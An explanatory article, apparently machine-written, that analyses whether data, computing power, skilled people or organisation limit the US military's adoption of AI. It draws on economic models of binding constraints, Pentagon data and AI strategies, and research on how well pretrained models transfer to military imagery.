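# Data, computing power or skilled people: what limits military AI

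## What does it mean for one input to limit military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use. They want it for finding targets, planning operations, steering drones and running their offices. Its use is growing, at least in the United States, but Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American systems are still mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. One influential explanation for the slow spread is a shortage of data from real operations. Other explanations are a shortage of computing power, a shortage of skilled people, or delays in buying, approving and testing systems. Each explanation suggests a different policy, and a government that acts on the wrong one can spend a lot of money and gain very little.

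Military AI falls into four groups, and they differ a good deal in what they need. One is recognising objects. The US Navy sends underwater drones to search the sea floor for mines, and models on those drones pick out suspicious shapes in sonar recordings. An official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, told gCaptain that the work had helped halve the time a search takes. Another group is supporting decisions. Staffs in the US war with Iran have used the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir, to speed up targeting; by Steckler's account American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. (Maven contains recognition models too, so the groups overlap.)

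Another use is steering vehicles and weapons. The Ukrainian startup The Fourth Law supplies a guidance module at about 300 dollars per drone. Such modules keep a drone flying at a target that the pilot has already chosen, even if the radio link breaks. The last use is office work. The Pentagon (officially the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people have used it, and that about half a million seem to use it nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count from a senior official. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither measures how much useful work people do with the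 platform.

### From a recording to a unit

The mine-hunting drones show how a military model is built. A drone passes over the sea floor and records sonar. Such recordings are operational data, meaning data that military sensors, units and networks record in real operations or exercises. People mark which shapes in the recordings are mines and which are rocks, and engineers train a model on the marked examples. They may start with a pretrained model, one already trained on broad, mostly civilian data, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data from the specific task.

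A crew can't yet use a model that works on an engineer's computer. Testers have to find out how often it misses a mine. Security officials have to approve it, because software needs an "authority to operate" before it may run on a US military network. Engineers have to fit it to the drone's processor and to the screens the crew already uses, and the crew has to learn when to trust it. The result is fielded capability, which units can use in operations, rather than something that works in a laboratory or a demonstration.

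Computing power is needed at two points on this path. Training a model takes a lot of it, usually in a data centre. Inference, the running of a trained model, takes some every time someone uses the model, and a drone that has lost its link needs the processor on board. Skilled people are needed at nearly every point, including specialists who label data, train models and test them, and people in units who know what to do with the result.

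A delay can arise at any of these points. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a gain in the retraining step for the Navy's underwater drones. By the Navy's figures, updating a model used to take six months, and new commercial tools cut that by 97 percent, to a few days, at an exercise in the fall of 2023. With ChatGPT, the delay came after the model had been built. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment on 9 February, but staff could use the product only from 31 August, after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. More military data of any kind would hardly have brought that date forward.

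### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Economists measure how much an input limits output by its shadow price, which is the gain in output from one more unit of that input with everything else held fixed. If $Y$ is output and $X_i$ is the amount of input $i$, the shadow price is the partial derivative $\partial Y/\partial X_i$. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, given the current amounts of the others.

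The idea has been applied mostly in development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to long lists of reforms that poor countries could not carry out all at once. They proposed that a government estimate how much a small relaxation of each constraint would add to welfare (the constraint's Lagrange multiplier) and begin with the largest. Once a constraint stops binding, its multiplier is zero. They also warned against starting with whatever looks worst. Removing even a very high tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing in a country where nobody wants to invest. Similarly, an armed force with a badly neglected archive of unlabelled video can gain little from organising and labelling it if no unit has permission to run the resulting model.

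*Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises* gives the example of making aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. If the acid runs out first, adding another mole of anhydride produces no more aspirin. The exercise includes the important caveat that real constraints are rarely this clear-cut.

### Inputs that can and cannot replace each other

Suppose that fielded capability $Y$ depends on data $D$, computing power $C$ and talent $T$. If none of the three can stand in for another, output equals the smallest input:

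$$Y=\min(D,\,C,\,T)$$

Here the units are such that one unit of output takes one unit of each input. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If the inputs can partly replace each other, a common choice is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y=\left(aD^{\rho}+bC^{\rho}+cT^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad a+b+c=1$$

The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ express how much each input matters. The number $\rho$, which is at most 1 and not 0, sets how easily one input can replace another, and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma=1/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho=1$ the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, $\sigma$ falls towards zero and the formula approaches the smallest-input rule.

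With $\rho=-1$ and equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of the inputs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI (2026)* gives a two-input example whose numbers fit this case. An office uses ten units of software and ten units of analysts' time to produce ten units of reports. Doubling the software raises output by only a third, to 13.33, because the analysts' time stays the same.

The harmonic form suits cases where several necessary steps each take time or money and these amounts add up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for two computing processes that an AI developer needs side by side. As one process becomes more efficient, further gains in it have less effect on the whole. Labelling, training and testing a military model are steps of roughly this kind.

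Now some numbers, all of them invented. Let an armed force have 60 units of data, 100 of computing power and 80 of talent.

| Change | Output, smallest-input rule | Output, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 76.6 |
| 20% more data | 72 (+20%) | 82.4 (+7.6%) |
| 20% more talent | 60 (no change) | 80.9 (+5.6%) |
| 20% more computing power | 60 (no change) | 80.0 (+4.4%) |

Data is the binding constraint in both columns. Under the smallest-input rule, its shadow price is 1 and the other two are zero, so only more data helps. Under the harmonic mean, the shadow prices are about 0.54 for data, 0.31 for talent and 0.20 for computing power, so more of any input helps and the best choice also depends on cost. If 20 percent more data costs twice as much as 20 percent more talent, hiring is the better purchase, even though data is still the binding constraint. People who agree that data is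 scarcest can therefore reasonably differ on what to buy.

Researchers have not settled which rule describes real AI work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research staff and computing power can replace each other at AI firms. When they counted raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two can easily replace each other. When they instead counted the number of frontier-scale experiments that the computing power could support, the estimate was about zero, close to the smallest-input rule. Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive. The result could also be different for an armed force, which also has to approve and integrate what it buys.

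Under either rule, adding enough of the scarcest input makes another input the constraint. Under the smallest-input rule, raising data from 60 to 80 raises output to 80. Talent is then just as scarce as data, so more of either one alone adds nothing. Under the harmonic mean, more data keeps raising output, but even unlimited data would raise it only to about 133. An argument that data is the constraint may therefore have been right five years ago and be wrong today, quite possibly because people acted on it.

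The limiting input can also differ between applications and between countries. A drone that encounters a new type of mine probably needs recordings of that mine, or something very like them. An office chatbot arrives already trained, but its operator needs enough computing power to run it for a million people. Steckler notes that American makers of cheap drones lack alternatives to Chinese components. Chinese makers presumably do not have this problem. He also expects that a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers he lists, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. There may therefore be no single answer to what limits military AI, and an answer is of little use unless it is tied to a particular application, country and time.

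Organisation fits awkwardly into a list of inputs, since it affects what all the others yield. One way to write this is

$$Y=A\cdot F(D,\,C,\,T)$$

where $F$ is either of the rules above and $A$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the organisation turns inputs into use. At $A=0.5$ the harmonic output in the example drops from 76.6 to 38.3, and 20 percent more data adds 2.9 units where it used to add 5.8. Raising $A$ itself by 20 percent adds 20 percent to output, more than the same proportional increase in any single input under the harmonic mean. And where approval works as a gate, $A$ is simply zero until the approval comes.

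Two theories that Steckler draws on suggest that $A$ matters. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change internally to use a technology at scale. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding holds that states gain military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, and that inventing it is not enough.

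Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, adds a case that concerns remotely piloted aircraft more than AI. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow drone, but treated the drone mainly as an extra sensor for helicopter pilots. It kept the pairing until 2025, although units had begun to leave their Shadows at home. The Army had the aircraft, the crews and hundreds of millions of dollars. The Shadow was also growing obsolete, so organisation was not the only problem.

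### How to tell which input binds

Market prices don't show the shadow price of a sonar recording, meaning the value of having one more. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) addresses the same problem for workers' skills by looking for indirect signs of scarcity: a high price, a change in output when the supply changes, attempts to get around the shortage, and the success of those who need little of the scarce input. The paper argues that an input is a binding constraint only relative to the inputs it is used with, so testing one input alone cannot show whether it is the limit. Three tests carry over to military AI.

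The most direct test of whether an input limits military AI is to see what happened to output when that input increased. If a force suddenly had far more labelled video and its fielded models got no better, data was not the constraint. But inputs seldom rise one at a time. A war brings recordings, money, volunteers and looser rules at once, and any of them could explain a later success. The best cases are those where only one thing changed, or where the changes came in a known order.

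What users pay for or wait for can also help show which input is the limit. Santos and Hani caution that visible prices mislead where somebody rations or subsidises a good, as with capped interest rates or cheap electricity that keeps failing. Armed forces mostly do not buy their own recordings at a market price, so a shortage is more likely to appear as a queue, and the months spent waiting can serve as a rough substitute for a price.

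Contract prices also offer some evidence of which input is scarce. In 2025 the Navy awarded $16.5 million for developing, deploying and retraining models on underwater drones, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The following year it signed a $99.7 million deal with the same company, Domino Data Lab, so that its drones could learn new mines in days instead of months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. The second deal is worth about six times as much and largely pays for a faster update of the model after a new recording. But Iran had mined the Strait of Hormuz in the meantime, which increased the Navy's need, so the higher price alone doesn't show that any input had become scarcer.

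The remaining test is how those who are short of an input manage without it. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* relays an example from Hausmann, that the few animals thriving in the Sahara include many camels and hardly any hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Drones over Ukraine show a similar pattern. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them cheap craft that a person flies by video feed. A growing number trail a fibre-optic cable, which defeats radio jamming without on-board AI. Fully autonomous drones would also withstand jamming, but there are almost none, so something that autonomy needs is scarce. Finding out whether that is training data, on-board processors or reliability requires comparing systems that differ in a single input.

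Much of the public evidence is weaker, because it consists of officials saying what they lack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that "capacity for compute is going to be difficult for us to overcome", according to Harper's report. Other officials have said much the same about data. They rarely estimate how much output would rise if they got what they asked for, which is the quantity that matters. Officials also speak for the programmes they run, and a stated need is often the first step in a budget request.

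Even answers from people with no stake in the matter may be unreliable. Rodrik questioned the value of asking successful firms about their main problems, because those firms have already adapted to whatever is scarce. Hahn replied that firms might still worry about a shortage they have adapted to, and that the constraints on existing firms may differ from those that keep new firms from appearing. Both points apply to military AI. The head of a working programme can describe what slows it, but nobody can do the same for projects that never began because they had no data. *Are Managers' Perceptions of Constraints to Growth Reliable?* raises the further concern that managers asked about one obstacle may really be reporting their general confidence in business.

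Military hierarchies add their own bias. In 2024 the Army was still publishing papers in praise of the Apache–Shadow pairing, months after announcing that it would end the programme, and Steckler blames a culture that rewards people for reporting success. Officials' actions are better evidence than their statements. Stanley also said that the Pentagon should choose models of the right size for each job to cut the cost of inference. If it does move its office users to smaller, weaker models, it will be accepting worse performance as a workaround, and that will be a much stronger sign of a computing shortage than his remark.

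## Why do defence planners call data the scarce input?

Defence planners call data the scarce input because military AI needs recordings of war, or of exercises that come close to it, and these are hard to buy. A recognition model learns its rules from examples and does best on things that resemble them, but sensor data from war has little in common with sensor data from civilian life. *The Geopolitics of Data*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes, which would gain nothing from recordings of civilian traffic. A rival can buy similar processors and hire similar engineers, but the recordings are mostly secret and come from operations it did not fight. On this argument, the force that holds such recordings and prepares them for training should end up with the better military AI.

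Some steps of this argument are weaker than others. Examples from the setting of use matter more for recognising mines than for office work, since military memos are written in much the same English as any others. Researchers can measure how well civilian data substitutes for military data, and the answer probably varies by task. Rivals cannot copy a combat record, but that doesn't make it useful. Even if it is useful, data may not be the binding constraint, because the record's owner may already have more data than its engineers can process.

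### The argument in 2020

Around 2020, Americans mostly used the argument that data is the scarce input to explain why China might win. Ryseff (2020), in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, summed up the conventional wisdom: elite researchers and faster computers had kept the United States ahead, but data now mattered more, and Chinese experts believed that their country's large population and lax privacy rules gave it a lasting lead. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had called data the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia.

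*Messier than Oil* (2020), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rejected that conclusion but kept the part of the argument that concerns war. CSET's analysts thought that comparing two countries' total data was almost meaningless, since each application needs its own kind. They proposed asking who first reaches the "experimentation phase" for a given application, the point at which the relevant data is stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. They also expected commercial data to matter little for AI in military operations, because the needs of such systems depend on the environment and neither commercial data nor the models trained on it transferred well. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had a similar objection to the oil comparison and, according to an essay in War on the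 Rocks, treated data as "mineral ore".

CSET made its claim about transfer two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the claim has held up poorly for office work. The Pentagon now gives its whole staff commercial models that were useful for such work from the first day. The claim may have held up better for sonar or aerial video. The brief acknowledged that new methods could make large real-world datasets less relevant, but its analysts were unsure whether those methods would suit military needs.

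CSET's version of the argument also favours the United States rather than China. If combat data is very useful and civilian data is of little use, the United States has the advantage because it has fought the most in recent decades.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explained why military data should be scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they treat machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, which in statistics means filling in missing information. When a good gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as butter does when the price of bread falls. Cheaper prediction therefore makes data more valuable, along with judgment, which here means deciding what each outcome is worth. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they warn that war may offer less of both than business does.

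They sort military tasks by how good the data is and how clear the goals are. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of the work. Intelligence and planning also produce a lot of data, but people have to decide what matters in it. In targeting, the goal may be clear but the data poor, so an automated weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Strategy and command lack both good data and clear goals.

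Goldfarb and Lindsay see neglect as only one reason why war data is sparse. Opponents also have good reason to hide, deceive and tamper with the data that a model learns from. If a model becomes good at solving a problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to change the problem, so an archive of combat data can quickly lose value. Their analysis supports the view that data is scarce in war, but it gives no reason to think that data is the only limit, since more recordings wouldn't help a commander who can't decide what the operation is for.

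### From the 2020 data strategy to the 2026 AI strategy

In the executive summary of its September 2020 data strategy, the Department of Defense told its leaders to treat data "as a weapon system". It predicted in the full strategy that labelled training sets, and the models engineers build from them, would increasingly become its most valuable digital assets. Units were to tag, store and catalogue data as soon as it was created, automating as much of this as possible.

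The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a memo issued by Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks on 5 May, set out five "data decrees". They required the department's organisations to share data as widely as possible, since all of it was a resource for the whole department, list it in a common catalogue, let other software reach it through open, machine-readable interfaces, store it in forms not tied to one system, and protect it using industry best practice. All five decrees concern existing data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Data Analytics AI Adoption Strategy* followed in 2023.

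Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists the advantages that the United States should build on: computing, model innovation, entrepreneurs, deep financial markets, and the "combat-proven operational data" that its forces and intelligence agencies gathered over two decades. Hegseth adds that no other military can replicate that data, but his orders cover computing power and skilled people as well as data.

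| Subject | Order | Deadline or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Services and agencies hand their data catalogues to the chief digital and AI office, which may release any data to cleared users with a valid purpose | 30 days for catalogues, 7 days to justify a refusal |
| Computing power | The department invests "substantial resources" in access, from data centres to processors in the field | None |
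| Talent | Services use special hiring and pay powers and submit plans for AI staff | 60 days |
| Models | The office arranges with suppliers to deploy the newest commercial models | 30 days after public release |
| Blockers | A Barrier Removal Board waives rules that no statute requires | Monthly meetings |

The chief digital and AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. The blockers Hegseth named were data sharing, authorities to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. He also listed seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a programme for AI-enabled simulation. Users were to first demonstrate each project within six months.

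So the strategy presents data as something the United States has in abundance and fails to use. Hegseth put it more bluntly at SpaceX's headquarters three days later. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that too much of the data is "stranded" in separate programmes, where the people who could use it cannot see it. According to the strategy, the decisive variables are cycle time and adoption rates, not data. The 30-day rule fits poorly with the idea that combat records give the advantage, because it covers publicly released models that companies trained mostly on civilian data.

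Neither the memo nor the reported speech includes a measure of how much the two decades of recordings would improve a model. American forces spent most of that time fighting insurgents who had no navy or air force. Video of pickup trucks in Afghanistan is probably of limited help in finding a Chinese missile launcher under a camouflage net. According to another essay in War on the Rocks, the armed forces collected petabytes of data in Afghanistan that rarely informed strategy. This shows that a very large archive can go largely unused, but the complaint was about how leaders used statistics and doesn't show that the recordings would make poor training data.

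In *From Data to Victory*, an article in the Pentagon's own journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) make a stronger version of the data argument and criticise Hegseth's. They call the lack of large amounts of high-quality data a fundamental limitation in warfighting. They contrast this with computer code, where models improved quickly because examples are plentiful online and answers are fairly easy to check. They want armed forces to compete for "analytic superiority", which means being better than the opponent at collecting and processing data, building models from it and putting those models into military systems, while spoiling the opponent's attempts to do the same.

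They give six common reasons why such projects fail, and only one is poor or missing data. The others are unsuitable computing infrastructure, an inaccurate model, a model that never leaves the laboratory, poor integration with operational systems, and users who lack training or don't work well with the machine. They value a "good enough" model in the right system more than the newest one. They criticise the January strategy for pursuing the "latest and greatest" without saying which uses matter most.

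One of their cases supports the data argument fairly well. In 2007 the National Security Agency, where Goldman works, deployed a system called Real Time Regional Gateway in response to roadside bombs in Iraq. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids and patrols. Because the agency processed the data inside Iraq, information that used to take days or weeks to reach troops arrived within hours or minutes. New sources helped, but so did combining them and delivering the results faster, and we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

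Another of Grossman and Goldman's cases suggests that data is not always the scarce input. By their account, Ukraine's target-locking software gave it an edge over Russian jamming in 2024, but Russia regained the advantage a year later with fibre-optic cable, which required no better training data.

### Four different shortages

When an official complains of a lack of data, any of four things may be wrong. Perhaps nobody recorded the event, or somebody recorded it and did not keep the file. Perhaps the file exists but the people building the model can't get at it. Or they have it, and nobody has marked what it shows. A simple product keeps these apart:

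$$D=R\cdot k\cdot s\cdot l$$

The amount of data that engineers can train on is $D = R k s l$, where $R$ is the amount recorded, $k$ is the share kept, $s$ is the share of the kept data that developers can reach, and $l$ is the share of the reachable data that is labelled. Suppose a force records 1,000 hours of video, keeps half, gives developers access to a fifth of that and labels a tenth of what they can reach. It can then train on 10 hours. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but ordering the release of files costs far less than flying another 1,000 hours.

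The factors can also depend on each other. If the labellers have time for only 10 hours of video, opening the whole archive still leaves the force with 10 labelled hours. Until the force hires more labellers, the engineers gain only a better choice of which 10 hours to label.

The best evidence that data is scarce concerns data that exists but is not shared. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of business leaders and former officials that advises the Pentagon, published *Building a DoD Data Economy*, a 90-day study for which it consulted almost 100 data leaders. It names access as the central obstacle to using data across the department. In some situations, the board learned, the postal service was still the fastest and most reliable way to move large amounts of data, and staff combined data from different networks by copying it onto hard drives or DVDs. Some of the causes are contractual.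 The Pentagon often lacks the rights to data from systems that it subscribes to or builds with companies, and contractors can lose revenue by opening their systems. Other causes are a habit of hoarding data and of putting the security of each system first.

Individual analysts face delays too. An essay in War on the Rocks says a typical analyst spends up to 80 percent of working time finding, getting access to and cleaning data, though this is only a rough guide based on the essayist's conversations with analysts. More recently, Robert Shaffer, the deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, told a conference in Tampa that his toughest challenge was adoption, which included giving AI access to the material it needs within the right security environment, GovCIO Media reported. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, then second in command at the chief digital and AI office, said that none of the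 AI being deployed would succeed unless the Pentagon put its "data house in order". Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) adds that the department had split up Advana, its largest analytics platform, which had grown to serve too many purposes.

The history of the data catalogue suggests that the obstacle is organisational. Hicks ordered the department to list its data in a common catalogue in May 2021. Hegseth cited her memo in January 2026 when he gave the whole department 30 days to hand over what it had. In April the Department of the Air Force (2026) published a data strategy in which it still counted the lack of a self-service catalogue among its technical gaps, though it may well have sent the Pentagon a partial list by then. The Defense Innovation Board had meanwhile concluded that the department "does not need more data strategies" and should carry out the ones it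 had. The Navy approved another strategy in July, which promises to make data easier to find and share (U.S. Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026).

The board mainly surveyed people who work with data, and a similar survey of testers or recruiters might have found a different main obstacle. Refusing to share data is also sometimes reasonable, because a pooled archive is a better target for spies. The 2020 strategy warned that competitors would gain if they obtained American training sets.

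Missing labels are harder to document, partly because officials use similar words for different things. The Air Force says it cannot discover or access most of its data because too little has been tagged and catalogued. These tags describe a whole file, for instance as radar data from a certain aircraft on a certain day, whereas a training label marks an object such as a truck in a particular frame. The Air Force's complaint is therefore mostly about finding files, and the data would still need labelling even with better tags. Some participants in the Defense Innovation Board's study did ask for tools to label and validate datasets, and one military strategist told the board that the Pentagon was not prepared to staff the data stewards and curators it would need. Labelling military images takes people who can tell one launcher from another and are cleared to see secret material. The shortage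 of labels is therefore largely a shortage of skilled labour, although engineers experience it as a shortage of data.

There is little public evidence about recordings that are made and then lost. The Department of the Air Force lists a failure to enforce its data retention policy, but only in a single line without a figure, and such a failure could also mean that units keep files they should have deleted. In a related problem, a naval architect told the Defense Innovation Board that most results from before the 1990s from towing tanks, where engineers pull model ships through water, exist only on paper in inaccessible archives. Staff could still scan those reports, but they cannot recover a deleted recording, so poor organisation can lead to a real shortage of data.

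Some complaints about data fit none of the four. INFORMS's *Data as a Strategic Asset* (2026) reports that the US Army regards data as a strategic asset second only to its people. Yet many Army units aren't built to use more of it, according to Myers (2026) in *The Army wants its units to use more data*. The Modern War Institute's *We Wanted to Implement Data-Driven Operations During an Army Exercise* found little data training among the courses open to soldiers. Better data would do little for those units. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* treats data as one of six inputs, alongside a clear mission, computing infrastructure, technical talent, user feedback and a budget. It traces many of the Pentagon's largest difficulties to bureaucracy and structure.

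Data is scarce in the strict sense only when nobody has recorded the events. Even here, organisation plays a part. One service member told the Defense Innovation Board about airmen who arrived with ideas for apps, and sometimes with finished code. When security staff asked what would happen if the Russians got into the database, everyone went back to pen and paper, which leaves nothing for a model to learn from. But no reform will produce recordings of a mine that an enemy has kept secret, or of a naval war with China that has not happened. Hegseth's orders on data access deal with catalogues and the release of files, so they don't address this shortage. Exercises can supply some of the missing data, as long as the side playing the enemy behaves like the real one.

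## How far can pretrained models replace military data?

Pretrained models can replace most of the military data needed to train a language model, part of what a model for ordinary camera images needs, and so far rather little of what a radar model needs. They save data because much of what a model learns is general. An image model has to learn edges, textures and shapes before it can learn anything about tanks, and it can learn these from billions of everyday photographs. It then needs far fewer examples to tell a T-72 from a lorry than a model trained from scratch.

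A pretrained image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a good model gives similar objects similar lists. The simplest way to use it is to leave it unchanged and give a new picture the label of the most similar labelled example. Engineers can also fine-tune the whole model, or add a small number of new weights and train only those, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The number of military examples they need depends on how well the pretraining fits the task.

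### How much data is a pretrained model worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this at OpenAI for text and computer code. They trained some language models on the programming language Python from nothing. Others they first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then fine-tuned on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from nothing, to predict Python equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it follows a power law:

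$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, the values that training adjusts. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives the following.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
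|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | about 475 |
| 30 million | 326 million | about 11 |

With little Python, pretraining adds the equivalent of hundreds of times the data in hand. The formula is only rough here, and for the smaller dataset Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off their measured curves. With a hundred times as much Python, the ratio falls to 11, and the total of real and transferred data grows only 2.5-fold. A model ten times larger would raise the transferred data by a factor of 2.4. If military tasks followed the same law with similar constants, buying a pretrained model ten times larger would help about as much as collecting a hundred times more data, and the case for data as the scarce input would be weak.

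The law holds only where task data is scarce, and Hernandez and colleagues tested it only on Python. When data was plentiful, their small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. They also tried pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Before any fine-tuning, this was equivalent to only about ten times as much Python data as pretraining on text alone, less than they had expected, and they advise training on data from the target task where possible. Since even other programming languages are an imperfect substitute for Python, street photographs are unlikely to be a good substitute for radar images.

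### The transfer gap

The 2021 law has no ceiling, since a larger model always adds more effective data. It also leaves out the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a different formula, taken from earlier work on images:

$$L=(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta}+E$$

$L$ is the error on the new task, $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. $A$ is a constant, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from those in the 2021 law. $E$ is the error that no amount of data can remove. As pretraining grows, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ approaches zero and the error approaches $G f^{-\beta}+E$, where $G$ is the transfer gap.

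The dispute over military data is largely about the size of $G$. If $G$ is zero, enough civilian pretraining brings the error down to $E$, and military examples are helpful but not necessary. If $G$ is large, more civilian data eventually barely reduces the error, and only more examples from the task itself will help.

Barnett took one language model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on small samples of five datasets, for a total of 750 training runs. The table gives the fitted gaps. Its last two columns, calculated from his constants, show how much of the removable error ($L-E$) would disappear if the model at the end of its pretraining were either pretrained forever or fine-tuned on ten times as much data.

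| Dataset | Gap $G$ | Cut from unlimited pretraining | Cut from ten times the task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 20% | 13% |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2% | 41% |
| Emails of the company Enron | 0.60 | 18% | 31% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia of an invented world | 2.57 | 2% | 25% |

More pretraining is the better use of resources only for the mathematics papers. It helps least with the invented encyclopedia, because a model can't learn the biographies of fictional people from any other text. $G$ can be misleading on its own. The cat genome has a small gap, but Barnett thinks this is because a genome looks nearly random to a language model, so there is little to learn from it.

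Barnett's study covers one model size and mostly text. The formula shows that more pretraining cannot close the gap for a given model, but not whether a larger model could. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps, but he did not test this.

For images, the most favourable result for pretraining comes from Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*. They pretrained small image models on up to 1.2 million photographs, fine-tuned them on four collections, and concluded that the amount of pretraining data mattered most, then model size, and fine-tuning data least. They state this ranking more firmly than their results support. The exponent for each input measures how fast the error falls as that input grows. On one collection, the exponents were 0.62 for pretraining data and 0.38 for fine-tuning data, but on another they were 0.61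 and 0.59. By a second measure of error, fine-tuning data mattered slightly more than pretraining data on two of the four collections.

All four collections consist of ordinary photographs, and two come from the same image library as the pretraining data, so the gap was probably about as small as it can be. Yang and colleagues also used a formula that adds up separate terms for each input, so a shortage of fine-tuning data leaves an error that no amount of pretraining removes. Barnett reached the same conclusion by a different method.

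### Camera images of tanks and trucks

CSET judged in 2020 that civilian data and models hardly transfer to military operations, which in effect assumes that $G$ is large in every case. None of the tests below measures $G$ itself, but they show where that assumption looks right.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for ordinary cameras. Eight families of fast object detectors, all trained on civilian pictures, were run on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames show people, cars and armoured vehicles such as the T-72, some of them in snow or half hidden by trees. The best detector came close to 30 percent in average precision, a score that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms, up to a perfect 100. The task was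 easier than a real one because cars and tanks counted as a single class, "vehicle".

Fine-tuning on another civilian dataset of drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is "still crucial". They may well be right, but they did not train any of the detectors on military images, so their test shows that civilian training falls short but not how much military training would add.

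Larger models that connect images with language can recognise objects they were never trained to detect, but are poor at locating them in an image, according to *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes letting an ordinary detector find candidate objects and a language-and-image model name them.

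Aerial and satellite images are harder still for pretrained models. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors on 3,592 of these images, without fine-tuning, by giving them the names of 80 kinds of object to look for. The best detector found a quarter of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were false. Another found only 218 of 86,558 objects. When that detector was given only the names of the objects in each image, about three on average, its score rose roughly fifteenfold. Tsourveloudis concludes that the main problem is confusion between names, but it can't be the whole problem, because the detector still missed about 97 percent of the objects when given the right names.

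The poor results are partly due to the test. Its categories include both "vehicle" and "small car", and it requires a detector to distinguish a liquid cargo ship from an oil tanker. The best detector's scores, which combine the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, also ranged from 53 percent on one of the source collections to 12 percent on another.

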